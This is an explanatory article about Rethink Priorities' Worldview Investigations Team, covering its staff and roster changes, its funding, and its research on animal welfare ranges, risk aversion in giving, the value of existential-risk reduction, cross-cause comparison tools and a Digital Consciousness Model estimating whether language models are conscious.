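# The researchers of Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team and their work

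## Who are the team's researchers, and how has the group changed?

The Worldview Investigations Team (WIT) is a small group of philosophers and quantitative researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities, foundations and individual donors on where their money is likely to do the most good. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. By the time Davis became sole chief executive, it had more than 60 staff and worked on animal welfare, global health and development, and AI policy. WIT launched in January 2023, and its published rosters have listed between four and seven people.

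The team writes mainly for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. People in the movement sort giving into cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare and the reduction of catastrophic risks. Comparing two projects within one cause area is hard but familiar work. For example, an economist can estimate how much each of two malaria charities spends per death averted. Comparing projects across cause areas is harder because they measure results in different units. Health economists count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Animal advocates may count hens freed from cages. People who work on existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, count hundredths of a percentage point of risk removed. Converting between such units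 is the first problem listed in *Worldview Investigations Team*, Rethink Priorities' overview from early 2023.

A donor who supports both a malaria charity and a hen charity has already settled on some rate of exchange between a child's life and a hen's misery, even if only implicitly. Field studies can tell the donor how many bed nets or empty cages a dollar buys, but not what the rate should be. That depends on what hens feel and how much those feelings count, which are questions philosophers can help with. Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025) report in *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* that Rethink Priorities that year supported decision-makers whose budgets ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. If WIT's advice improved the division of such sums by even one per cent, the gain would cover the team's yearly costs. It is much harder to show whether the advice does this, and the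 organisation still mostly reports its output and immediate effects.

Uncertainty complicates the comparison further. The usual tool for handling it is expected value, the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The WIT researcher Laura Duffy gives an example with two buttons (Rethink Priorities, *Laura Duffy*, list of work). Button A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and button B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 99% chance of saving none. The expected value of A is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and that of B is 0.01 × 1,200 = 12. Someone who maximises expected value would press B, but many thoughtful people would press A. Much of the spending on catastrophic risks resembles B, in that it has a small chance of doing a great deal of good.

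The team also works on moral uncertainty, which means having to act without knowing which ethical view is right. Some funders respond with "worldview diversification", splitting the budget among several outlooks and looking for the best projects within each. A common version has three outlooks: a longtermist one, which gives great weight to the far future, and two focused on the near term, one counting only humans and the other counting animals as well. Rethink Priorities pointed out in the 2023 overview that this arguably leaves out a fourth, because longtermists can also either count animals or leave them out. At the time, the team wanted to model how adding the fourth would change the division of money. In most of its projects, WIT takes a question on which philosophers are unlikely to agree, finds the narrow version that a funder faces, and builds a model of that.

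### From invertebrates to a standing team

The team's work began before the team existed, when Rethink Priorities' researchers studied whether invertebrates are sentient, meaning able to feel anything, in some of the organization's earliest research. Invertebrates vastly outnumber vertebrates, yet nearly all the money for animals goes to vertebrates. That split makes sense if invertebrates feel nothing, but it probably isn't the best one if they do feel. The researchers decided what would count as evidence, chose observable traits to serve as proxies for sentience, and then searched the scientific literature for each trait in each kind of animal. A species with enough of the traits probably deserved more attention from donors than it had received.

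Two animals may both be sentient and still differ in how much good or bad their lives can hold. Jason Schukraft, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, took up this remaining question in a five-part series on moral weight, again looking for measurable proxies. Bob Fischer joined in 2021 and ran the follow-up, the Moral Weight Project, which estimated the welfare ranges of farmed species between May 2021 and October 2022. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can experience, usually expressed as a fraction of the human distance. Meanwhile, other staff had studied the burden of depression, the standard measures of disease and what moral uncertainty implies for longtermism. In January 2023, Rethink Priorities brought this kind of work together in a formal team led by Fischer.

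WIT has worked from the start both as a consultancy for organisations in the movement and as a think tank with its own agenda. One early commission was a set of short studies on worldview diversification for a major funder. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities introduced the team's six members and announced its first large project, a model that would let users compare, for example, corporate campaigns for farmed animals with work on AI safety. The organisation had just hired two programmers, Chase Carter and Agustín Covarrubias, to speed up the model's release. The team planned to use surveys of people with relevant expertise to inform the model's inputs, and a series of reports to examine the assumptions that most affected its results.

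### The researchers

Fischer is an associate professor of philosophy at Texas State University and directs the Society for the Study of Ethics & Animals. Rethink Priorities' *Bob Fischer* shows that he has kept both posts throughout. His academic publications cover animal ethics, other areas of applied ethics, and epistemology, the theory of knowledge. His work for the team is broader and includes the moral weight of juvenile insects, bargaining between ethical outlooks, and the welfare of digital minds.

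Hayley Clatterbuck was also a professor when she joined the team, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where she wrote on probability, evolutionary biology and animal minds. Unlike Fischer, she has since resigned that post. She moved to Los Angeles and teaches classes at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) alongside her research for WIT.

The third philosopher, Derek Shiller, has a doctorate in philosophy and has written on consciousness, the philosophy of probability and metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Before joining Rethink Priorities, he was lead web developer at The Humane League, an animal advocacy group, according to Rethink Priorities' *Derek Shiller*. That job has some bearing on the team's neutrality, since WIT's colleagues now estimate how much good The Humane League's cage-free campaigns do per dollar.

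Arvo Muñoz Morán is an economist with a background in mathematics and philosophy and an MPhil, a two-year master's degree, in economics from Oxford. He had been a research analyst at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, and in his first years on the team he also worked for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre for research on how to do the most good. The team's other economist was David Bernard, who publishes as David Rhys Bernard. When he joined, he was finishing a doctorate at the Paris School of Economics on forecasting and causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. He had also held fellowships at Berkeley and the Global Priorities Institute.

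Duffy earned a bachelor's degree in statistics at the University of Chicago and helped run an introductory course on effective altruism there. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, Duffy earlier worked as a community organiser in Montana during the 2020 election campaign. Duffy joined Rethink Priorities as executive research coordinator for Davis, while also working on the team's models.

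David Moss, who later became the team's director, was not on the 2023 roster. According to Rethink Priorities' *Our Team*, Moss studied philosophy at Cambridge, does academic research in moral psychology, and worked for several years on a regular survey of the effective altruism movement. Moss is also the organisation's principal research director and is listed in both WIT and its survey team.

In 2023, the group consisted of three philosophers, two economists and a statistician. Their published biographies don't indicate any training in neuroscience or machine learning. This mattered little for comparing charities, but it became more of a weakness once the team began to assess whether AI systems are conscious.

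### Arrivals, departures and changes of title

The dated rosters below come from Rethink Priorities' announcements and staff pages. Each shows the team on a single date, so most changes can be dated only to within some months.

| Date | People on the team | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Fischer (leader), Bernard, Clatterbuck, Duffy, Muñoz Morán, Shiller | First full roster |
| April 2024 | Fischer, Clatterbuck, Muñoz Morán, Shiller | Bernard and Duffy gone |
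| Summer 2024 | Clatterbuck, Fischer, Moss, Muñoz Morán, Shiller | Moss added |
| March to November 2025 | Moss (director), Clatterbuck, Duffy, Fischer, Muñoz Morán, Shiller | Duffy back, as Researcher |
| April 2026 | Moss, Clatterbuck (Senior Research Manager), Duffy, Fischer, Muñoz Morán, Shiller (all four Senior Researchers), Jamie Elsey (Senior Research Advisor) | Elsey added; Clatterbuck and Duffy promoted |

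Bernard's departure is the clearest case. He joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, in January 2024, so he left WIT sometime in the preceding seven months. According to Open Philanthropy, his first job there was to find and rank new causes in which it might make a large difference, which is close to his previous work. The grantmaker is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *David Bernard* describes a later post as associate program officer for "capacity building" in global catastrophic risks, which roughly means helping the field's people and organisations grow. By July 2026, his title was program officer.

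Duffy left Rethink Priorities and later returned. By the spring of 2024 Duffy was a policy analyst at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank in Washington, and criticised President Biden's tax pledge in *Biden's Budget Demonstrates the Problems With his $400K Tax Pledge*. *Paying for Progress* (Ritz and Duffy, 2024), a longer budget plan, followed that July. Duffy is credited on a December 2024 WIT paper about how to model digital consciousness, and by January 2025 again described the job as researcher at Rethink Priorities, working mostly on comparisons between causes. By April 2026 Duffy had moved from Researcher to Senior Researcher. After Rethink Priorities launched a donation fund in May 2026, Duffy answered readers' technical questions about the model behind it.

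The team's leadership also changed. Fischer was Senior Research Manager in June 2023 and still had that title in April 2024. That summer, when the team invited questions from the public, Rethink Priorities listed Moss as a member and described WIT's purpose as improving the use of resources "within and beyond" effective altruism, whereas the original overview mentioned only the movement itself. By March 2025, Moss was Director of Worldview Investigations and Fischer was a Senior Researcher. A year later, Rethink Priorities gave Clatterbuck Fischer's former title of Senior Research Manager. There is no public explanation for these changes. Fischer's continuing professorship might have something to do with them, but that is a guess. Five of the six people introduced in 2023 were on the team in 2026.

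Elsey is the only newcomer on the rosters after Moss, and already worked for the organisation as a survey researcher. Elsey has a doctorate in clinical psychology from the University of Amsterdam and a background in neuroscience, according to Rethink Priorities' *Jamie Elsey*, which is some of the training that the original six lacked. The April 2026 staff page lists Elsey among both the survey staff and WIT's researchers, so Elsey seems to hold a shared post, as Moss does.

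### The AI Cognition Initiative

The biggest change in the team's subject matter has been the move towards AI. A draft website from October 2025 presented a new research group called Rethink Priorities' *Synthetic Cognitive Systems Initiative*. Its five researchers were Clatterbuck, Fischer, Moss, Muñoz Morán and Shiller, who were all of WIT except Duffy. The following month, Davis and colleagues announced the group under its present name, the AI Cognition Initiative, as one of three new ventures for 2026. At its founding, it was largely a new name for people and projects that the team already had.

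The AI Cognition Initiative studies AI systems as moral agents, whose choices can be right or wrong, and as moral patients, whose interests might count for their own sake. It took over two lines of work from WIT. One is the Digital Consciousness Model, a statistical model of the evidence for and against consciousness in AI systems and animals. The other is research on how willing AI agents are to take risks. A third line of work developed from a fellowship programme in which team members supervised early-career researchers on technical studies of introspection, preferences and personality in language models.

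In mid-2026 the initiative advertised two remote posts to outside candidates, each with a deadline of 12 June and a salary between $75,900 and $125,400. The first, described in Rethink Priorities' *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Technical Focus)*, was for someone who could run experiments on open models with little help and examine their internal workings as well as their outputs. The researcher would study, for instance, whether a model's apparent preferences are genuine and whether it keeps a stable identity across conversations. The second, described in Rethink Priorities' *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Economics Focus)*, was for an analyst of the market in companion AI, meaning chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The first year's work would include projecting the market's growth and studying whether a few global companies are likely to dominate it.

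Both advertisements listed the jobs under the Worldview Investigations department, so the initiative had not split off from the team. However, it raises money under its own name, through a Rethink Priorities donation page titled *AI Cognition Initiative* that is separate from WIT's. The names of anyone hired in 2026, for these posts or others on the team, are not in the public record.

### Who pays for the work

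WIT's budget is small compared with the budgets it hopes to influence. Davis and colleagues put its 2025 expenses at about $825,000, roughly a seventh of the $5.75 million they estimated for the organisation's main areas together. At the end of September 2025 the team held $445,000, enough for six to seven months at that rate. Its leaders said they could use up to $2 million more by the end of 2026, including $825,000 to expand the comparison of causes and $130,000 to study how law and society should respond if AI systems turn out to be conscious. They also complained that few funders support work across causes. A foundation devoted to one field has little reason to pay for research that might lead it to give elsewhere.

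Most grants to Rethink Priorities are restricted to a specific project or cause. Unrestricted funding has therefore mattered more to WIT than its share of the budget would suggest. The Moral Weight Project and the early work on digital consciousness both started with it. Rethink Priorities credits its research on comparing causes to six years of support from individual donors.

Among institutions, the best documented funder is Coefficient Giving. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, a private foundation, and took its present name in November 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*. In a statement on conflicts of interest, Rethink Priorities acknowledges grants from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, as well as commissioned research for Coefficient Giving and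 GiveWell. The statement covers the whole organisation, so it does not show how much of this money reached WIT. OpenAI's support is easier to trace to the team. Rethink Priorities says a grant from the company paid for three papers on how the preferences of AI systems should relate to those of their users, but does not give the amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker in this field, is not in the conflict statement, but Rethink Priorities lists it among funds to which it might one day direct donations.

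That list exists because the group now helps to distribute money as well as give advice. On 20 May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Most of the people who run it come from WIT and a sister group, the Interdisciplinary Research Team. They charge no fee, and all donations go to the recipients. However, the Navigation Fund has donated to Rethink Priorities in the past and is one of the funds that the Cross-Cause Fund covers. Rethink Priorities says that it plays no direct part in its funders' grant decisions and that it makes its own estimate of every fund's cost-effectiveness. Outsiders can check the second claim only as far as the estimates and the assumptions behind them are public.

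## What have they argued about comparing ways of doing good?

Fischer's Moral Weight Project tried to use evidence about animals to weigh benefits to hens against benefits to people. The team then considered what to do when the project with the highest expected value will probably achieve nothing.

### Fischer on how much animals can feel

In *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, Fischer (2023) wanted to express changes in an animal's welfare in DALYs so that analysts could compare animal and human charities on one scale. The key quantity is the welfare range, the difference between an individual's best and worst states. For humans, "best" means the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably below the most intense pleasure a person can feel.

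Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with made-up numbers. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's, and a caged hen spends the year halfway down the negative half of her range, while a cage-free hen spends it only a quarter of the way down. Going cage-free then spares each hen 25% of the negative half of her range. Since 25% of 10% is 2.5%, this averts the equivalent of 0.025 DALYs per hen per year. The calculation assumes that lives can go as badly as they can go well. If chickens could suffer nine times as intensely as they could enjoy themselves, while the human range stayed symmetrical, the same change would avert 0.045 DALYs, even though a chicken's welfare range would still be 10% of a human's.

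Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the project started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for. Pleasure and pain may signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare options on a single scale, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals that differ in how they represent the world, make decisions and respond emotionally could also differ in how intensely they feel. The researchers chose more than 90 traits that might reflect such differences and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each one in 11 farmed species. One trait was reversal learning, the ability to switch to a new behaviour when the old one stops earning a reward.

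There is no agreed way to turn a list of traits into a number, so the researchers built several scoring models. They left some out of the final estimates, including one that critics could have accused of stacking the deck in favour of animals and one that lacked too much data. They combined the others by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the range of plausible ones. They also adjusted for the possibility that some species experience more moments per second than humans do, and for the probability that each species is sentient at all. These are some of the results, as fractions of the human range:

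| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The figures date from January 2023. Oxford University Press published a book version, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, in 2024. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer reports that the basic method did not change and still thinks that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain.

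The median of 0.332 for chickens compares the intensity of experiences at a single moment and leaves out how long each animal lives, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. It also assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Fischer's team thinks that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two-thirds but not by much more, because most other theories of welfare also give pleasure and pain a large role. A two-thirds cut would put chickens at around 0.11.

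Perhaps the hardest objection is that the traits might be good evidence that an animal feels pain but poor evidence of how much. Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, notes that someone could be certain that shrimp feel pain and still think it too slight to give them priority, though Buhler does not defend this view. The literature may also be biased in animals' favour, since researchers seldom report that a species lacks a trait. Fischer accepts that this is a good objection, but replies that scientists know very little about most animals' lives, that some of the unknown traits will probably turn out to be present, and that the models already give lower scores when data are missing.

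In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer considers the extreme case in which chickens and humans have equal welfare ranges. Some people reject such a result because of what it would imply for spending. Fischer replies that these implications come from combining the result with a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and that the theory deserves at least as much suspicion as the result. Others find it unbelievable that a chicken could suffer as intensely as a person. Fischer replies that nobody has been able to check such intuitions against the truth, as forecasters check their predictions, and that irrelevant facts affect these intuitions. In an experiment by Bratanova and co-authors, compared with a control group, participants who were told that people hunt a certain marsupial for food thought it less likely that the animal could suffer.

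He also suggests that the worst pain might be equally bad for a simpler mind and a more sophisticated one, even if the simpler mind distinguishes three grades of pain and the other distinguishes 99.

These are good reasons not to dismiss the estimates out of hand. They help much less in choosing between 0.33 and 0.03 for a chicken, because Fischer's team has no independent check on its own numbers either. The published interval for chickens runs from almost nothing to nearly the human level, and it reflects what the project established better than the median does.

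### Clatterbuck and Duffy on risk

In October 2023 WIT began publishing the CURVE sequence, a series of reports in which Rethink Priorities examined the common beliefs that donors should maximise expected value and that doing so favours reducing existential risk over everything else.

Suppose one project will certainly produce 100 units of good and another has a 1% chance of producing 20,000. The expected value of the gamble is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200, twice that of the safe project. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes by shrinking the probabilities of better ones. In her working example, she squares these probabilities. A 1% chance then counts as 0.01%, so the gamble is worth 2 units, far less than the safe project's 100.

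In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck showed that the same formula can favour opposite causes, depending on what the donor is averse to. In a stylised example, a donor can either help 100 million shrimp slightly or help 1,000 people a great deal. The shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient, in which case helping them does a million units of good, so the expected value of helping them is 100,000 units. Helping the people does 40,000 units of good for certain.

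A donor who mainly wants to avoid terrible states of the world favours helping shrimp even more strongly, because the worst state is one in which vast numbers of shrimp are suffering. Squaring the 90% chance that shrimp feel nothing reduces it to 81%, so the donor in effect treats shrimp sentience as 19% likely. Compared with doing nothing, helping shrimp is now worth 190,000 units, and helping people is still worth 40,000.

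A donor who mainly dislikes the thought of achieving nothing instead squares the 10% chance of doing any good. That leaves 1% of a million units, or 10,000, so helping people now ranks first. Clatterbuck finds this a more principled way to favour humans than declaring that their pain matters more, since it is hard to say why human pain should be multiplied by 10 and not 100.

In Clatterbuck's example, helping chickens comes out ahead both on expected value and for a donor who fears achieving nothing. Helping a million chickens does two million units of good if they are sentient, which is 90% likely, so its expected value is 1.8 million. For the donor who fears achieving nothing, the value should be 0.81 × 2 million = 1.62 million. Clatterbuck's table gives 810,000, apparently an arithmetical slip, but the ranking would be the same with the corrected figure.

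The philosopher Hilary Greaves and co-authors object that someone who wants to make a difference themselves cares about being the cause of good things, when what matters is that good things happen. Clatterbuck asks readers to imagine 1,000 possible futures. An expected-value maximiser will accept an action that improves only one of them, as long as it improves that one enough. Clatterbuck thinks a person could care how many of the futures get better without caring about being the one who improved them. That makes the attitude understandable, but someone who cares only about total welfare still has little reason to adopt it.

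Duffy applied similar formulas to more realistic projects in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* The table below gives some results for moderate levels of risk aversion. Scores are roughly powers of ten per $1,000 spent, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between columns, so it is best to compare projects within a column.

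| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

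The two existential-risk rows assume that the benefits last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. If they last only 100 to 1,000 years, the expected value of these projects is roughly comparable to that of cage-free campaigns.

Even a moderate dislike of risk can change the order. Someone who maximises expected value would give up the certainty of saving 10 people for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. In Duffy's model, a person who required at least a 3% chance before making that trade would fund none of the existential-risk projects.

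Cage-free campaigns did well under nearly every attitude to risk that Duffy tried. That result depends partly on Fischer's work, since Duffy assumed an average welfare range of 0.29 for sentient hens. If the range were only 0.01 to 0.04, Duffy expected the campaigns would still beat the Against Malaria Foundation, but by less than a factor of ten. The inputs for the shrimp-ammonia project are weaker. In the model, it averts about 1,500 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 19 for the malaria charity, but the project is hypothetical, and Duffy borrowed its cost and chance of success from a different shrimp project.

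One reader of the sequence pointed out that risk aversion also has awkward consequences, such as leading people to choose an option when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success. The team replied that it mainly wanted to explore what the alternatives imply, and did not argue for them at length.

### Muñoz Morán and Bernard on the far future

People who put existential risk first usually appeal to the size of the future. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, examined how much that future is worth under different assumptions. The model adds up the value of each coming year, multiplied by the chance that humanity survives to see it. If r₁ is the risk of extinction in the first year and v₁ the value of that year, the total is

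(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

Reducing the risk of catastrophe in one year raises the chance of reaching all the later ones. The benefit depends on how risky and how valuable those later years are. If the risk stays high forever, averting one catastrophe achieves little, because another will probably follow soon.

Muñoz Morán combined four paths for extinction risk with five for the growth of value, making 20 scenarios, and calculated the benefit of cutting the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. If risk and value stay constant, the cut is worth about four hours of the world as it was in 2023. In the "time of perils" scenario, risk is high now but falls sharply if humanity gets through the present danger. If value also grows with the cube of time, as some models of settling space assume, the same cut is worth about 54,600 years of the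 world as it was in 2023.

Even within the time of perils, the benefit is only about three days if the value of each year stays constant. Believing that the present is unusually dangerous is therefore not enough to make preventing extinction overwhelmingly important. But someone who maximises expected value must also count the larger scenarios. A 1% credence in the largest one adds 546 years to the average benefit, far more than the smaller scenarios could. The dispute is then again about whether a small probability of enormous value should decide where the money goes.

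Bernard studied how quickly forecasts get worse to help assess predictions about the far future. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, he used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash transfers and deworming, that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. He used a statistical method to predict later results from earlier ones, and found that the errors grew gradually and roughly linearly over time.

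He then asked how much someone should trust a forecast as it gets noisier. In his model, people start by expecting a project to have no effect, then move closer to the forecast the more reliable it is. When the variance of the forecast's error is nine times that of their initial beliefs, they give the forecast a weight of 10%, so a prediction of 100 units of good counts as 10.

The post gives two different estimates of how long this takes. The weight falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 according to the summary, but after 1,600 and 18,000 years according to the introduction. Both pairs fit a steady growth in error, but at rates that differ almost threefold. Either way, Bernard extrapolated many centuries ahead from 20 years of data, and he warns that other reasonable choices give very different results.

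In a discussion of *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review by the blogger JKM, a commenter questioned Bernard's assumption that initial beliefs are equally firm about every period. Even before they see a forecast, people might be less sure what a project will do in 1,000 years than what it will do soon. If that uncertainty grew as fast as the forecast's error, the forecast would keep its full weight. Bernard's data show that predictions get worse with time, but the size of the discount comes mostly from the model.

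### The tools

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model combined much of this in software. Rethink Priorities credits Carter, one of the programmers hired in 2023, on the post that introduced the model, and Shiller explained and defended it in public. Users can compare, for example, cash transfers with work on nuclear risk. They enter a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws from those ranges many times to produce a range of results. The results depend on the settings, so the model has no single headline figure.

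The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that no compelling decision theory takes seriously how uncertain we are about the far future and still supports effective altruism's usual priorities. When a reader raised this argument in Fischer, Clatterbuck and colleagues' *AMA* (2024), a public question session, Shiller conceded that the team had no compelling explanation of where Mogensen goes wrong, but thought it would be worse not to attempt the calculations.

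Two more tools followed in July 2024, in a series called CRAFT. The Portfolio Builder divides a budget among causes according to the user's attitude to risk and how quickly the benefit of extra money declines in each cause. The Moral Parliament is for making decisions under moral uncertainty. Users decide how much credence to give each ethical outlook and choose a rule for combining the outlooks into one decision.

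The rule for combining outlooks can matter as much as the outlooks themselves. For example, a donor might have 60% credence in an outlook that gives most weight to people and 40% in one that gives great weight to animals. Malaria nets score 10, pandemic preparedness 8 and hen campaigns 1 under the first outlook, and 1, 6 and 50 under the second. If the donor divides the budget by credence and spends each share on that outlook's top project, 60% goes to nets and 40% to hen campaigns. If the donor averages the scores, weighted by credence, hen campaigns come first with 20.6 and get the whole budget. If the donor picks the project that scores at least 5 under the most outlooks, pandemic preparedness wins, because it is the only one that does so under both.

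Clatterbuck found these differences striking when using the tool. Clatterbuck thought the choice of rule depends on what kind of community people want to be and which democratic ideals should guide its decisions, and hoped this would be easier to settle than some of the moral and empirical disputes.

### How the work changed the researchers' minds

In August 2024 four members of the team described how their own priorities had shifted. Duffy and Bernard had left by then and did not take part.

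Muñoz Morán came to favour animal welfare more. In theory he still mostly favoured maximising expected value, but he was struck by how much even modest risk aversion changed the results. Even with settings fairly favourable to existential risk work, the tools allocated most of the money to animal welfare and sometimes to global health.

Clatterbuck was also impressed by how well animal welfare held up, because the work is likely to succeed and affects huge numbers of animals. But Clatterbuck had grown more accepting of long-term causes that had not appealed at first, and now favoured spreading money across many causes.

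Shiller came to believe from the Cross-Cause Model that much of the long-term future's expected value depends on the direction it takes, not just on whether humanity survives. Shiller no longer thought reducing extinction risk was the best way to help, and tended to favour work on AI policy outside safety.

Fischer called himself a "chickens and children" effective altruist, drawn to causes where people can clearly make a difference. The uncertainties had made him more willing to see significant resources go to work that did not appeal to him. He did not expect to work on AI governance himself, but was glad that others were doing so.

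## What have they found about AI consciousness and AI decision-making?

In January 2026 the team released the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM), which takes much the same approach to AI that Fischer's project took to farmed animals. Nobody can directly observe a hen's experiences, or a chatbot's, if it has any. The researchers use "conscious" to mean that a system has experiences of its own, so that there is something it is like to be that system.

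### How the Digital Consciousness Model works

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) starts with 206 indicators, which are fairly concrete facts about a system, such as whether it consists mainly of carbon-based molecules or how well it solves a set of abstract visual puzzles. Experts estimate the probability that the system has each indicator. The indicators then count as evidence for or against 20 broader features, such as biological similarity, intelligence and self-modelling.

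People disagree about which features matter for consciousness, so the model includes 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which links consciousness to a central store that broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Others are informal views, such as the "Person-like" stance, which is based on whether dealing with the system feels like dealing with a person.

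For each stance, the model estimates how far the evidence should move someone's opinion if that stance is right. It starts with a prior, the probability of consciousness before any evidence is considered. Each piece of evidence then shifts the odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often that evidence turns up in conscious and unconscious systems. A ratio above 1 favours consciousness and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

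The team set these ratios by rating each link on two scales. "Support" is how much more common a feature is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones, and "demandingness" is how rare it is in unconscious ones. A feature rated overwhelming on both scales multiplies the odds by about 45 if the system has it. A feature with strong support that is strongly undemanding multiplies them by only 1.1 if present but by 0.14 if absent. Most systems have such a feature, so only its absence is informative. The team based the ratings on the literature and talks with specialists rather than measured frequencies, because nobody has a sample of AI systems known to be conscious or unconscious.

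The program runs hundreds of times to reflect the experts' uncertainty. If their average probability for an indicator is 80%, it is present in about 80% of the runs. The team then combined the results for the 13 stances, giving more weight to those that a separate group of 13 consciousness experts found more plausible. For example, a stance based on general analogies with living things got about three times the weight of one that ties consciousness to electromagnetic fields.

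### What the model found

The team applied the model to humans, chickens, "2024 LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots) and ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned users' keywords into stock questions. The paper's examples of 2024 LLMs include GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025. Every system started from a prior of 1/6, or about 0.17.

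| System | Who scored the indicators | Medians for single stances | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | The authors | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 0.20 to 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 2024 LLMs | 16 experts, 6 of whom completed the survey | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA | The authors | Up to 0.03 | 0.006 |

The evidence lowered the probability that language models are conscious on nine stances and raised it on four. Language models did best on the stance that emphasises complex cognition, and they also did well on the Person-like stance. Chickens beat them on every stance except these two, and did best on the one that emphasises controlling a body. ELIZA did badly even on the Person-like stance, which suggests that a superficially human style of conversation is not enough to score well there.

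The evidence on language models multiplies the odds that they are conscious by about 0.43. This likelihood ratio is the odds after the evidence, about 0.087 (0.08/0.92), divided by the prior odds of 0.2 (1 to 5, from a prior of 1/6). With the same evidence, someone who started at 50% would end at about 30%, and someone who started at 1% would end at about 0.4%.

This is the main reason Shiller and colleagues say their result shouldn't be read as an 8% chance that language models are conscious. They chose an average prior of 1/6 partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and they don't claim it is correct. They are more confident in the direction of the evidence and in the ranking of the four systems, which stayed the same when they tried average priors from 10% to 90%.

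Even the ratio of 0.43 is approximate, because combining the stances is not a Bayesian step. Suppose two stances had equal weight, and the evidence multiplied the odds by 10 on one and by 0.1 on the other. If the starting probability were 1/6 (about 17%), the two results would average about 34%, so the evidence would seem to favour consciousness. The same evidence would seem neutral with a starting probability of 50%, because the average would be exactly 50%.

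The paper describes its headline figure as a weighted average, but it looks more like the median of the pooled runs. The paper reports 0.08 with equal weights too, yet four of the 13 stances had medians above the prior, one of them at 0.57, and none had a median below 0.02. The mean of those 13 medians must be at least 0.09, which would put the likelihood ratio above 0.5. Someone who divides their belief among the stances should use the mean, which would make the evidence against consciousness a little weaker than the headline figure implies.

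The model makes two simplifying assumptions that have opposite effects on its results. It treats indicators of the same feature as separate pieces of evidence, although several may reflect one underlying ability. This can count the same evidence twice and make the result too strong. The authors think the problem is limited, because related indicators affect the result only through the feature they share. In each run, the model also sets each uncertain indicator to present or absent independently of the others, so related traits appear together less often than they should and extreme results are too rare.

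The surveys are a more basic weakness. The result for chickens is based on two people's answers. For language models, the team averaged the experts' scores before running the model, so the results don't show how much the verdict would vary between experts. Some indicators also require judgements close to the question at issue. For example, an expert's answer on whether a language model has consistent preferences depends partly on what they think a preference is.

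### Objections and replies

The published criticism is mostly in the forum discussion of *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* (arvomm [Muñoz Morán], Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2026). Vasco Grilo argued there that experts can't justify the weights they give to stances, and compared them to seven-year-olds choosing between formulas for gravity, whose averaged answers would be precise but badly wrong. Grilo would rather see research to reduce the disagreement than action based on a consensus of guesses.

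Shiller replied that he has a favourite stance but did not push for it, because the team wanted a result that people who disagree could broadly accept. Muñoz Morán added that using the experts' weights gave almost the same result as using equal weights. That answers a worry about modest changes in the weights, but it doesn't help someone who is convinced of one stance, since the answer for language models could then be anything from 0.02 to 0.57, depending on the stance.

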